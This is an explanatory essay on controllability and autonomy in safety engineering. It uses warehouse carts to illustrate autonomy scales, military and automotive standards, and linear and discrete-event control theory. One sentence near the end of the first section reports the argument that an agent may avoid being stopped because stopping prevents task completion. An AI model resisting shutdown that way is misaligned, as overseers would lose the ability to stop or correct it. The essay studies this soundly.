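# Controllability of automated systems and intelligent agents in safety engineering

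## What automated systems, agents and control are

In safety engineering, controllability is the property of a machine that lets a person or an external system stop it, correct it or take over its job. The term applies to machines as different as conveyor belts and programs that book flights. Disputes about controllability arise because machines determine their actions in different ways. An automated system follows a procedure that its designers fixed in advance, without a person acting at each step. An intelligent agent selects actions based on their predicted results. Autonomy is the extent to which a system makes decisions without outside direction, and engineers measure it on several competing scales.

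### One warehouse, two carts

A hypothetical warehouse cart comes in two versions. Cart A follows a line painted on the floor from the goods entrance to the packing tables and back, and stops at the same stations every time. Cart B gets a list of deliveries from the warehouse staff each morning and works out its own routes and the order of the deliveries. Both carts have the same red stop button, which cuts power to the motors.

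Real warehouses use both. Cart A is a simple automated guided vehicle and cart B is an autonomous mobile robot. A central unit schedules and routes every vehicle in a guided-vehicle system, whereas mobile robots negotiate with machines and other systems and make these decisions locally, according to the literature review *Planning and control of autonomous mobile robots for intralogistics* (2021). A robot like cart B typically navigates with a map it builds from cameras and laser range-finders. Most of the commercial models' speeds listed in *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) are between 1.5 and 2 metres per second, a brisk walk. One safety standard covers both kinds of cart. It requires a driverless truck to have an emergency stop, and brakes that engage when the power fails or when the truck loses control of its speed or steering, according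 to ANSI's summary, *ISO 3691-4:2023*. So when someone presses the button on cart B, the brakes engage regardless of what the route-planning software is computing.

Four more terms come from ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies. A *controller* is the authorised person or external system that intervenes. By day this is the floor supervisor, and at night it may be the fleet-management software. A visitor can also press the stop button but is not a controller, because visitors are not authorised. A *control point* is a place on a system's interface where the controller can apply an intervention, such as the stop button or the key switch for manual driving. Cart B has another, the screen where the supervisor edits the delivery list.

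A *safe state* is a condition that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A cart standing still with its brakes on is usually in a safe state, but not if it is in front of a fire door. A system can be safe even when it fails at its task, as when a cart is parked with its pallet undelivered. A cart that follows its line through a pool of oil is working as specified but is unsafe. ISO/IEC also count every uncertain state as unsafe, so a cart whose position nobody knows is in an unsafe state even if it turns out to be standing still in a corner.

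*Control transfer* is the handover of control points from one controller to another. When the supervisor turns the key to manual, the fleet software releases the steering and the drive, and the supervisor takes them over. The transfer changes which controller can alter the cart's motion, but it need not change the motion itself.

### Closed and open loops

Much of control engineering relies on feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook, defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the others. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks that cycle. A Pearson textbook gives a more practical test, calling a system closed-loop if it uses a measurement of its own output to compute its next action.

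Suppose engineers built a cart that drives forward for 12 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and then turns left. It should cover 18 metres. If the wheels slip by 5 per cent it covers 17.1, turns 90 centimetres early and hits the shelving, because nothing in the program measures where the cart is. That is an open loop. Cart A has a sensor that measures its sideways distance from the line, the error *e*, and a steering computer that works out a correction *u* from it. The commonest formula has three terms:

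u(t) = k₁·e(t) + k₂·∫e(t)dt + k₃·de(t)/dt

The first term steers back towards the line in proportion to the error. Used alone, it can leave the cart slightly to one side, for instance if a worn wheel pulls steadily to the left. The second term adds up past error and keeps correcting until that offset is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, so the steering also corrects for where the error is heading. Together, these corrections let the cart cope with slippery floors and worn wheels that nobody modelled. But feedback makes the cart weave if the constants are too large, because each correction overshoots further than the last, and it makes the steering twitch if the sensor is noisy.

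Both carts use feedback, so it does not distinguish them. Cart B also has a steering loop, and around it a wider loop in which it compares its progress with the delivery list and replans when an aisle is blocked. ISO/IEC do not treat open and closed loops separately either. Their examples are an air conditioner, which responds to the current and target temperatures, and a television, which responds to the remote control regardless of earlier button presses.

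The person at the stop button is also part of a feedback loop. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work perfectly, but he cannot stand up because his brain receives no signal about where his limbs are. Similarly, the power to change a machine's course is useless to someone who does not know it needs changing. If a supervisor takes three seconds to notice a problem and reach the button, a cart moving at 2 metres per second will have travelled 6 metres.

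### Why "fixed by design" is hard to apply

Cart B, like cart A, runs on a program, and its designers wrote every line of it, so the difference between the carts is not simply that designers fixed the behaviour of cart A alone.

Chess programs raised this difficulty at the start. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered a "dictionary" that would list the right move for every position, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. Shannon's program chooses instead. It scores a position *P* with a formula *f(P)* that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's pieces, and adjusts for such things as mobility. For each of its own moves it then looks at every reply and assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging one. It plays the move *i* that achieves

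max over i of [ min over replies j of f(position after i, then j) ]

If three moves are available and the worst replies to them leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, the program plays the first. Unless someone adds a random element, it always plays the same move in the same position, so its designer could in principle calculate that move beforehand. In practice, looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10⁹ evaluations, which would have taken a machine over 16 minutes at one evaluation per microsecond. Shannon thought that, given equal time, the machine might well play better than its designer.

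The chess program seems to meet both definitions, since its designers fixed a procedure for selecting actions by their expected results. I suggest sorting machines by what their designers fixed. Cart A's designers fixed its movements, while those of cart B and the chess program fixed a method of choosing movements, which depend on situations the designers never examined. In *Automation and Autonomy*, teaching slides on robotics, Murphy (2019) similarly distinguishes executing plans from generating them, and expects most robots to do both.

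By 1960, researchers already disagreed about whether such a method leaves people in charge. Wiener rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its scoring formula from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as saying that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel may well be right about where the goals come from, but that is little help to a supervisor ready to stop the machine, who needs to know what it will do in the next few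 seconds. Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but worried that they would do so only after the machine had finished.

The gap is wider for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts step by step. After training, developers can freeze the weights, which makes the network as fixed as any other program. Shannon wrote his scoring formula himself. With a neural network, however, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In safety work, ISO/IEC accept that a deep-learning system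 can therefore always have states that nobody identified during design.

This can happen to cart A as well. Suppose the engineers replace its line sensor with a camera and a network trained to recognise the line, and the cart then follows a strip of yellow packing tape lying across the floor. The cart has no goals and makes no plans, but it has done something nobody specified. A cart B that always takes the shortest path on a published map could be easier to predict, since anyone with the map could work out its route. Machines that choose among actions are often hard to predict, but a machine can have either property without the other.

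### Four moments at which a person can intervene

People can intervene in the design, before an action, while it is under way, or afterwards.

During design, the engineers of cart A can inspect every metre of the line on foot and repaint any stretch that runs too close to a workbench. *Autonomy*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes automation as open to exhaustive testing for this sort of reason, and autonomy as needing new verification methods. The engineers of cart B cannot inspect each working day in advance, because ten deliveries can be made in 3,628,800 different orders, not counting the routes between them. They set speed limits, closed areas and the goal instead. A badly chosen goal does damage even when every part works. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because the bottles cannot be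 sold. Several carts can also cause problems for each other that cannot be found by checking each route separately. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, traces deadlocks to robots that decide locally while sharing the same space, for example when two meet head-on in a narrow aisle.

**Before an action**, a person can approve or refuse it. With cart A there is almost no chance to do this, because whoever approved the line approved every trip along it. Cart B makes a new plan each time, and its supervisor could ask to see every one. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises against reviewing everything a software agent plans to do, saying that reviewers who must check everything get tired and approve without looking. The usual compromise is to ask only about risky actions, such as any route across the loading dock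 while lorries are reversing. Someone then has to define "risky" in advance, so part of the work moves back into the design.

**During the action**, the supervisor can stop the cart or override it by driving it manually. Both carts have the same button and brakes, but cart B's route is harder to predict. Cart A follows a line on the floor, so anyone can see where it is going. Cart B may turn at the next corner, and an odd detour may be a fault or a sensible way round a blocked aisle. When someone releases the button, cart A carries on along its line, but cart B plans its route again. If the supervisor stopped cart B because aisle 4 was wet, it may enter aisle 4 from the other end unless somebody marks the aisle as closed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades AI agents by the role left to the user, describes a similar problem. At its highest level, the user has only activity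 logs and an emergency off switch, and the paper lists what happens after someone uses the switch as an open question.

**After the action**, a person can try to undo it. Cart A has moved a pallet between two known stations, so someone can send the pallet back. Cart B may have moved three other pallets to reach the one it needed, and changed their locations in the stock database. To restore an entry, the supervisor needs its earlier value, and by then a colleague or another cart may have changed the entry again. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) therefore argues that an agent's software must save the old value when it writes the new one, since a log of the agent's actions may not contain it. Saved values cannot undo some effects, such as a crushed carton. One answer is to sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes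 STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services. STRATUS makes changes in small batches and rolls back any batch that did not improve matters. A check before execution refuses irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

Engineers and theorists draw different conclusions from such machines. Some engineers rate them on scales from automation to autonomy and choose safeguards to match the rating. ISO/IEC define a system as controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and they consider controllability important at every level of automation. Other engineers add a simple, verified backup controller that takes over when the complex machine is about to leave the safe region. Theorists look for tests of whether a system is an agent. Some argue that an agent may have reasons to avoid being stopped,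 because it can't complete its task once stopped, and some conclude that people should not build such agents. They disagree on three questions: whether people can take over from fixed automation in time, whether today's AI agents stop when told to, and what drawbacks each kind of intervention has.

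## Engineers' scales from automation to autonomy

Many engineers treat the difference between the two carts as a matter of degree. For each function, they work out how much the machine does and how much a person still does, then choose safeguards to match, without trying to settle whether cart B is an agent. They have built several scales for this since the 1970s, but the scales measure different things, so a machine that ranks near the top of one can rank near the bottom of another.

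### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how a person and a computer could jointly run the arms and sensors of a remote underwater vehicle. It lists ten levels, each a different way of dividing a decision between the person and the computer. The table condenses these levels, using cart B's delivery plan as the example.

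| Level | What the computer does | Cart B at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Staff work out every route themselves |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists all 3,628,800 orders for ten deliveries |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | The screen lists the three shortest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows the shortest, and staff do as they like |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The cart waits until the supervisor presses "go" |
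| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The cart leaves after 30 seconds unless the supervisor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The cart leaves at once and its route appears on the screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people if they ask | The supervisor has to look the route up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | The software reports only the detours it scores as important |
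| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The cart takes no input and reports nothing |

For control, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most. If the supervisor is busy on the phone, the cart stays idle at level 5 but drives at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out. The red button still works at level 9, but the supervisor is less likely to know when to press it. Wiener had the same worry about fast machines.

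Cart A does not fit the lower half of the scale, because it has no alternatives to offer. It sets off by itself, and if the fleet screen shows its position to anyone who looks, it is at about level 8. Cart B is at level 5 if it waits for approval. Cart A, which follows a painted line, therefore ranks above cart B, which plans its own routes, because the scale measures how small a part people play in a decision and ignores how the machine reaches it.

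A single number also does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split automation into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They wanted an objective basis for choosing what to automate, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work for operators.

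Both carts acquire their own information as they drive, although cart B also relies on staff for the delivery list. Both analyse it unaided and carry out their own movements. They differ mainly in the third function, selecting what to do. Cart A selects only steering corrections, since the people who painted the line had already selected the route. Cart B also selects the route, at level 5 if the supervisor must approve it and at level 7 if not.

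Such a profile is most useful when something changes. Suppose the cameras that detect blocked aisles fail, and staff type in blockages instead. Cart B still selects routes at level 7, but it now acquires information at a much lower level, so it may plan a route through an aisle that someone blocked ten minutes ago. An engineer with only one overall score for the cart could easily miss this change.

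### Which machines count as autonomous

Engineers who agree on how to divide up the work can still disagree about which machines count as "autonomous". The strictest definition is in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary standard for AI from the bodies that wrote the specification on controllability. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, reproduces this definition. An autonomous system can change its goal or its intended area of use without outside intervention, direction or supervision. A table in the standard lists six levels of automation, from none to full, and places autonomy in a separate row above them. A fully automated system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention, but it is still "heteronomous", meaning that others set its rules.

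Cart B is automated but not autonomous by that definition, because it cannot add a delivery to its list or start sweeping the floor. The same standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Cart B fits that description well, so under the same standard it is an agent but is not autonomous. Even cart A might be an agent if staying on the line counts as a goal.

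Most other definitions leave people to set the goal, a contradiction that bidt points out. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, defines an autonomous system as one that achieves a predetermined goal and adapts to the situation without human control or detailed programming. In ALFUS, a framework for unmanned systems from the US standards institute NIST, human operators or another system assign the goals. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes autonomous systems as formulating several courses of action and selecting one to achieve prescribed objectives, which Cart B does every morning.

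The UK Ministry of Defence requires more of an autonomous system in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, JDP 0-30.2 (2017). The doctrine describes an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands higher-level intent and chooses among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its individual actions may be unpredictable, although its overall activity is predictable. Cart B falls between the two. It chooses among routes, but a delivery list is hardly higher-level intent, and someone with the map and the list could in principle work out which route it will choose.

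The European Union's machinery regulation of 2023 defines autonomy by supervision instead. Mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. That wording seems to cover cart A as well as cart B. bidt objects that, under this definition, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those safety functions failed, although it would be more natural to say it had stopped being safe.

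| Definition | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Automated | Automated, and an AI agent |
| acatech | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| JDP 0-30.2 | Automated | Unclear |
| EU machinery regulation | Autonomous | Autonomous |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the system helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watch. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, and a level 5 system can also drive anywhere an ordinary driver could.

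Robotics researchers originally used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions. SAE International rejects the word for cars because people now use it for anything automated, which obscures whether a car depends on outside help such as data from other vehicles. It adds that even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users rather than govern themselves. It also avoids "control", because a driver who "does not have control" in the engineering sense may still have full authority over the car. The international version of SAE's document, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), advises against the same words.

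J3016 is of limited use for judging controllability, partly because manufacturers assign the levels according to the design rather than by measurement. A level specifies who is supposed to respond to a problem, which may differ from who does. For example, the person in the driver's seat of a level 3 car still counts as ready to take over even when asleep.

The J3016 levels also leave out decisions about whether, when and where to go, and by what route. J3016 applies only to road vehicles, but if engineers rated carts A and B in the same way, both would probably get the same level, because the main difference between them is that only cart B chooses its route.

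The levels directly affect intervention in one respect. SAE International expects a level 3 system to hand over the driving when the user asks, but a level 4 system may delay. For example, a car in a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles can leave the convoy first, since a person may be unable to drive safely that close to the car in front. Designers of highly automated cars may therefore have good safety reasons to let the system delay obeying a person.

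### Ranking software by whether anyone can step in

The US Department of Defense has a scale that depends much more directly on intervention. Its safety standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) normally rates a risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. That works poorly for software, because there is seldom a useful record of past failures from which to estimate a probability. For software, engineers therefore combine severity with a *software control category*, which depends on how much the software controls and on whether anyone or anything can detect a fault and intervene in time. (ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, also has classes for how easily people can avert harm.)

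Each combination gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
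| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: gives commands that a separate controller must complete, with redundant protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work, or cost between $100,000 and $1 million. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis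 nor safety-specific testing.

The braking software monitors cart B's camera and applies the brakes when someone steps into the aisle. The loaded cart weighs a tonne and could kill a person, so the severity is catastrophic. If someone steps out 3 metres ahead while the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, the cart would reach them in 1.5 seconds. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice and press the button, which is too late to stop the cart. If nothing else can stop it, the software is in category 1 and its index is 1.

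The engineers now add a laser scanner that is independent of the camera software and wired directly to the brakes. If the scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds, the cart rolls another 20 centimetres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre, so the cart stops after 1.2 metres, well short of the person. The software moves to category 2, but the index is still 1, so the engineers have to do the same analysis of the software even though the cart is much safer.

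They could go further and let the cart move only while an attendant holds down a button, with a second independent scanner as a backup. If this covers every hazard, the software is in category 3 and its index is 2, so nobody has to analyse the code. Or they could replace the cart with a small, slow one with a soft bumper, which could at worst injure someone badly enough to miss a few days' work. The severity is then marginal and the index is 3, even in category 1 with no scanner. In this example, limiting the possible harm saves more work than adding ways to intervene.

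The engineers can skip the required work, but if the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme manager receives a written finding that the software's contribution to risk is high. The manager must then document a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept a high risk.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether cart B plans its own routes, so the same braking software would get the same index on cart A. Airbag software can also be "autonomous" by the military definition. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so the definition applies if software alone fires it and nothing independent can block a false trigger. bidt, by contrast, mentions airbags as an old example of systems that act without human control and that nobody would call autonomous for that reason alone. For safety purposes,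 the military usage seems sensible, since a person can do nothing about a wrong decision until it is too late.

The scheme has a weakness when the software is a neural network, because the most demanding task on the list is analysing code, and what a network has learned is mostly in its weights. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) thinks that current safety requirements probably do not suit AI. Mutuel works at the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which has begun to revise its criteria for control authority and required rigour. The office divides AI into three broad levels: assisting people, teaming with people, and advanced automation. It splits the third level into decisions that people can override (3A) and decisions they cannot (3B), and expects to deal with systems up to 3A.

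The military standard has changed less. The Air Force's amended edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), added material on civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in conference slides also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise or replace it.

### From operator to observer

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice about how much to leave to people. Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington based their 2025 scale, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, on the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and treat it as separate from what the agent can do. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, would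 work at each of five levels.

At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as summarising an article. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*, who can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and use the emergency off switch.

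So at level 3, users may lose the ability to take over, well before they lose the ability to refuse an action. Someone who wants the option to finish the job by hand would have to choose a lower level than someone who only wants a veto.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also separates autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, much like Cart A. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for the user's opinion has more agency and less autonomy. Developers therefore have two separate safeguards, since they can limit agency by taking away tools or limit autonomy by requiring more consultation.

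The three researchers propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool, such as one that can edit a database, would have to renew the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it scored below a pass mark, they would repeat the tasks with more and more help from a user until it passed. The least user involvement it needed to pass would determine its level.

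One problem with this test is that it partly measures ability. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone might fail the tasks alone but pass with a user's help. It would then get a low autonomy level, although nothing in its design makes it wait for a person. Such an agent arguably needs a warning label more than any other. Adjacent levels can also differ little in practice. The researchers point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as a level 5 agent that does so unaided.

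### Whether levels mislead designers

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that a machine performs several functions at once, that people may delegate some and keep others, and that the mix changes during a mission. Cart B might drive itself down the aisles, wait for approval at the loading dock and then let an attendant steer it into a lift, so no single level would describe it. The board also thought that levels draw designers' attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. It wanted designers to choose which decisions to give to the machine and which to people in each phase of a mission, and to consider the trade-offs of each choice.

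*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw et al., 2013) lists among its myths that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development. It distinguishes *self-directedness*, or freedom from outside control, from *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help. A cart that picks its own routes but gets stuck on every door sill is self-directed but not self-sufficient, while a cart that could go anywhere safely but has to wait for permission is the reverse. A manager who sees higher levels as progress might remove the need for permission from both carts, and the first would then get stuck in more places.

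Some scales avoid part of this criticism. Parasuraman and his colleagues had already given each function its own level, and designers can draw up a new profile of levels for each phase of a job. SAE International assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car may be at level 1 on the motorway and level 4 while it parks itself. It also states that its levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, but I doubt that this helps much, because people will read the numbers 0 to 5 as a ranking anyway. A profile is a better answer, but it is no longer a single scale, so the critics are largely right on that point.

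Researchers also dispute whether levels of automation predict how well people will work with a machine. The human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned this in the opening paper of a journal's special issue, summarised in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. In the model, more automation generally improves routine work but makes it harder for people to cope when the automation fails.

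Jamieson and Skraaning mostly side with Kaber. They agree that researchers should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems designers of real workplaces face, because models based on how individuals process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Wickens claims to answer only some of the concerns, so it would be unwise to infer from a cart's level of automation alone how well its supervisor will cope when it fails. The warehouse would have to test the cart with the people who will supervise it.

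## Control as a property of the interface

Levels of automation describe how a machine and its staff divide the work. Control theorists usually look instead at what someone outside the machine can measure and change. If only these matter, a cart that plans its own routes is as controllable as one that follows a line, provided its displays and switches are as good. The mathematics behind this idea predates modern AI and was developed for physical plant and factories. ISO and IEC now apply a looser version of the idea to AI systems.

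### Two tanks and one pump

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a machine by its *state*, the least information about its past that is enough to predict how that past will affect its future. For two water tanks, the state is the pair of water levels. The inputs are whatever acts on the machine from outside, and the outputs are whatever someone can observe directly. In a linear system, where effects are proportional to their causes and add up, the equations in today's usual notation are

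dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

where *x* lists the *n* state variables, *u* the inputs and *y* the outputs. The matrix *A* contains the effects of the state variables on each other, *B* the effects of the inputs on them, and *C* their effects on the gauges.

A system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. To test this, engineers place the matrices B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable if and only if the combined matrix has rank *n*, meaning it has *n* linearly independent columns. Chen's *Controllability and Observability* gives the same test for systems that change in discrete steps.

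Suppose a pump fills tank 1, which drains into tank 2, which drains into a sewer. Each tank loses water at a rate of 10 per cent of its level per minute:

dh₁/dt = −0.1h₁ + u

dh₂/dt = 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

Here *h₁* and *h₂* are the levels in centimetres, and *u* is how fast the pump alone would raise the level in tank 1. The pump acts directly only on tank 1, so B = (1, 0). The extra water then drains from tank 1 into tank 2, so AB = (−0.1, 0.1). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and one pump can steer both levels.

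If someone removes the connecting pipe and drains tank 1 straight into the sewer, AB becomes (−0.1, 0), a multiple of B, so the rank falls to 1. The operator can still control the level in tank 1, but the pump no longer affects how tank 2 empties.

Suppose the pipe is in place, both tanks are at 20 centimetres, and the operator wants 20 in tank 1 and 30 in tank 2. The operator can fill tank 1 very quickly to 66 centimetres and switch off the pump. About 12 minutes later, tank 1 is back at 20, and tank 2 has peaked at about 33 and fallen to 30. But the levels will not stay there, because tank 2 is now losing 3 centimetres a minute and gaining only 2. At any constant pump setting, the two tanks settle at the same level.

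Controllability in this sense therefore guarantees that the system can reach a state, but not that it can stay there. The University of Newcastle's *Lecture 14* points out that it also does not specify the path to that state, which may pass through dangerous states. The rank test also does not account for the strength of the pump or the height of the tank walls. Engineers who need a safe state have to check all of this separately.

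*Observability* is the matching property for measurement. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. The test is whether the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ also have rank *n*. If the only gauge is on tank 2, the rows are (0, 1) and (0.1, −0.1), which have rank 2, and the operator can calculate the level in tank 1 from how fast tank 2 is rising or falling. If the only gauge is on tank 1, the rows are (1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which have rank 1. Nothing that happens in tank 2 affects tank 1, so tank 2 could overflow without changing the reading. An engineer who can afford only one pump and one gauge should put the pump on tank 1 and the gauge on tank 2.

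Kalman also worked out how much an outsider can learn about a system by experiment. Starting with the system at rest, the outsider sends a brief pulse into each input and records the outputs. Kalman proved that the outsider can use this record to identify the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, and nothing else. With the pump and the gauge both on tank 1, the record would be the same if tank 2 did not exist. Kalman's theorem covers only linear systems, and in 1963 nothing comparable was known for nonlinear ones. But he noted that E. F. Moore had already proved a closely related result for finite automata, which are machines that step between separate states, as digital computers do.

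### Events that nobody can prevent

A cart's working day is easier to describe as a series of events, such as entering an aisle or breaking down, than as quantities that change continuously. Ramadge and Wonham developed a theory of control for such processes in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) and explain it more simply in a survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They start with *L*, the set of all event sequences the machine can physically produce. A *supervisor*, usually a program, can disable some events, called controllable, but not others, such as a breakdown. Based on the events so far, it selects which controllable events to permit next, but it can't make any event happen.

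Engineers then write a specification *K*, the set of sequences they want to permit. The specification is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and K̄ contains every sequence in *K* together with all its beginnings. To check the condition, take any history that the specification permits and add any uncontrollable event that could physically come next. The longer history must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour in *K* if and only if *K* meets this condition and already contains all the beginnings of its sequences (leaving aside an empty *K*).

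Suppose cart B delivers to a loading dock where lorries reverse in. The four events are the cart entering, the cart leaving, a lorry arriving, and the lorry departing. The fleet software can prevent the cart from entering, but it cannot control the lorries. The warehouse's specification requires that the cart and a lorry never be in the dock together.

This specification is not controllable. It permits the history "the cart enters" but forbids "the cart enters, a lorry arrives", and a lorry can arrive after the cart enters. The stop button does not help, because a stopped cart would still be in the dock.

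When a specification fails the test, there is always a largest controllable specification inside it, which rules out as little as possible. For the dock, this is the rule that the cart never enters, which is safe but useless. The rule has to be this strict because a lorry might arrive at any time. If the warehouse installs a barrier for lorries, their arrival becomes controllable and the original specification passes, even though the cart is unchanged. The software then lets the cart in only when there is no lorry, and raises the barrier only when there is no cart.

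Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, which they say could represent autonomous vehicles in a factory. The supervisor can close every door except one. It must keep the animals from ever being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to where they started. The animals can occupy 25 combinations of rooms, but the least restrictive supervisor needs only two internal states. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own.

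*L* contains everything the animals could do, so how they choose their doors is irrelevant. In the same way, carts A and B differ in the theory only because cart B has a larger *L*. The guarantee therefore holds even if cart B plans badly, but engineers must list every possible event, and the number of joint states grows quickly. Ten carts with five positions each have 5¹⁰ joint states, or almost ten million. Ramadge and Wonham suggest splitting such problems into smaller ones, though supervisors that work separately can block each other when combined.

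### Why stopping takes less than steering

A supervisor can stop cart B without knowing anything about its plans, but would need to know a lot to steer it well. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained this kind of difference in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game for two players. The first player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The second, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wants the same good outcome every time. Here is such a table for a cart that may be knocked sideways by bumps in the floor:

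| Bump | Steer left | Straight on | Steer right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes cart left | 2 cm left | 1 cm left | On the line | Standing still |
| None | 1 cm left | On the line | 1 cm right | Standing still |
| Pushes cart right | On the line | 1 cm right | 2 cm right | Standing still |

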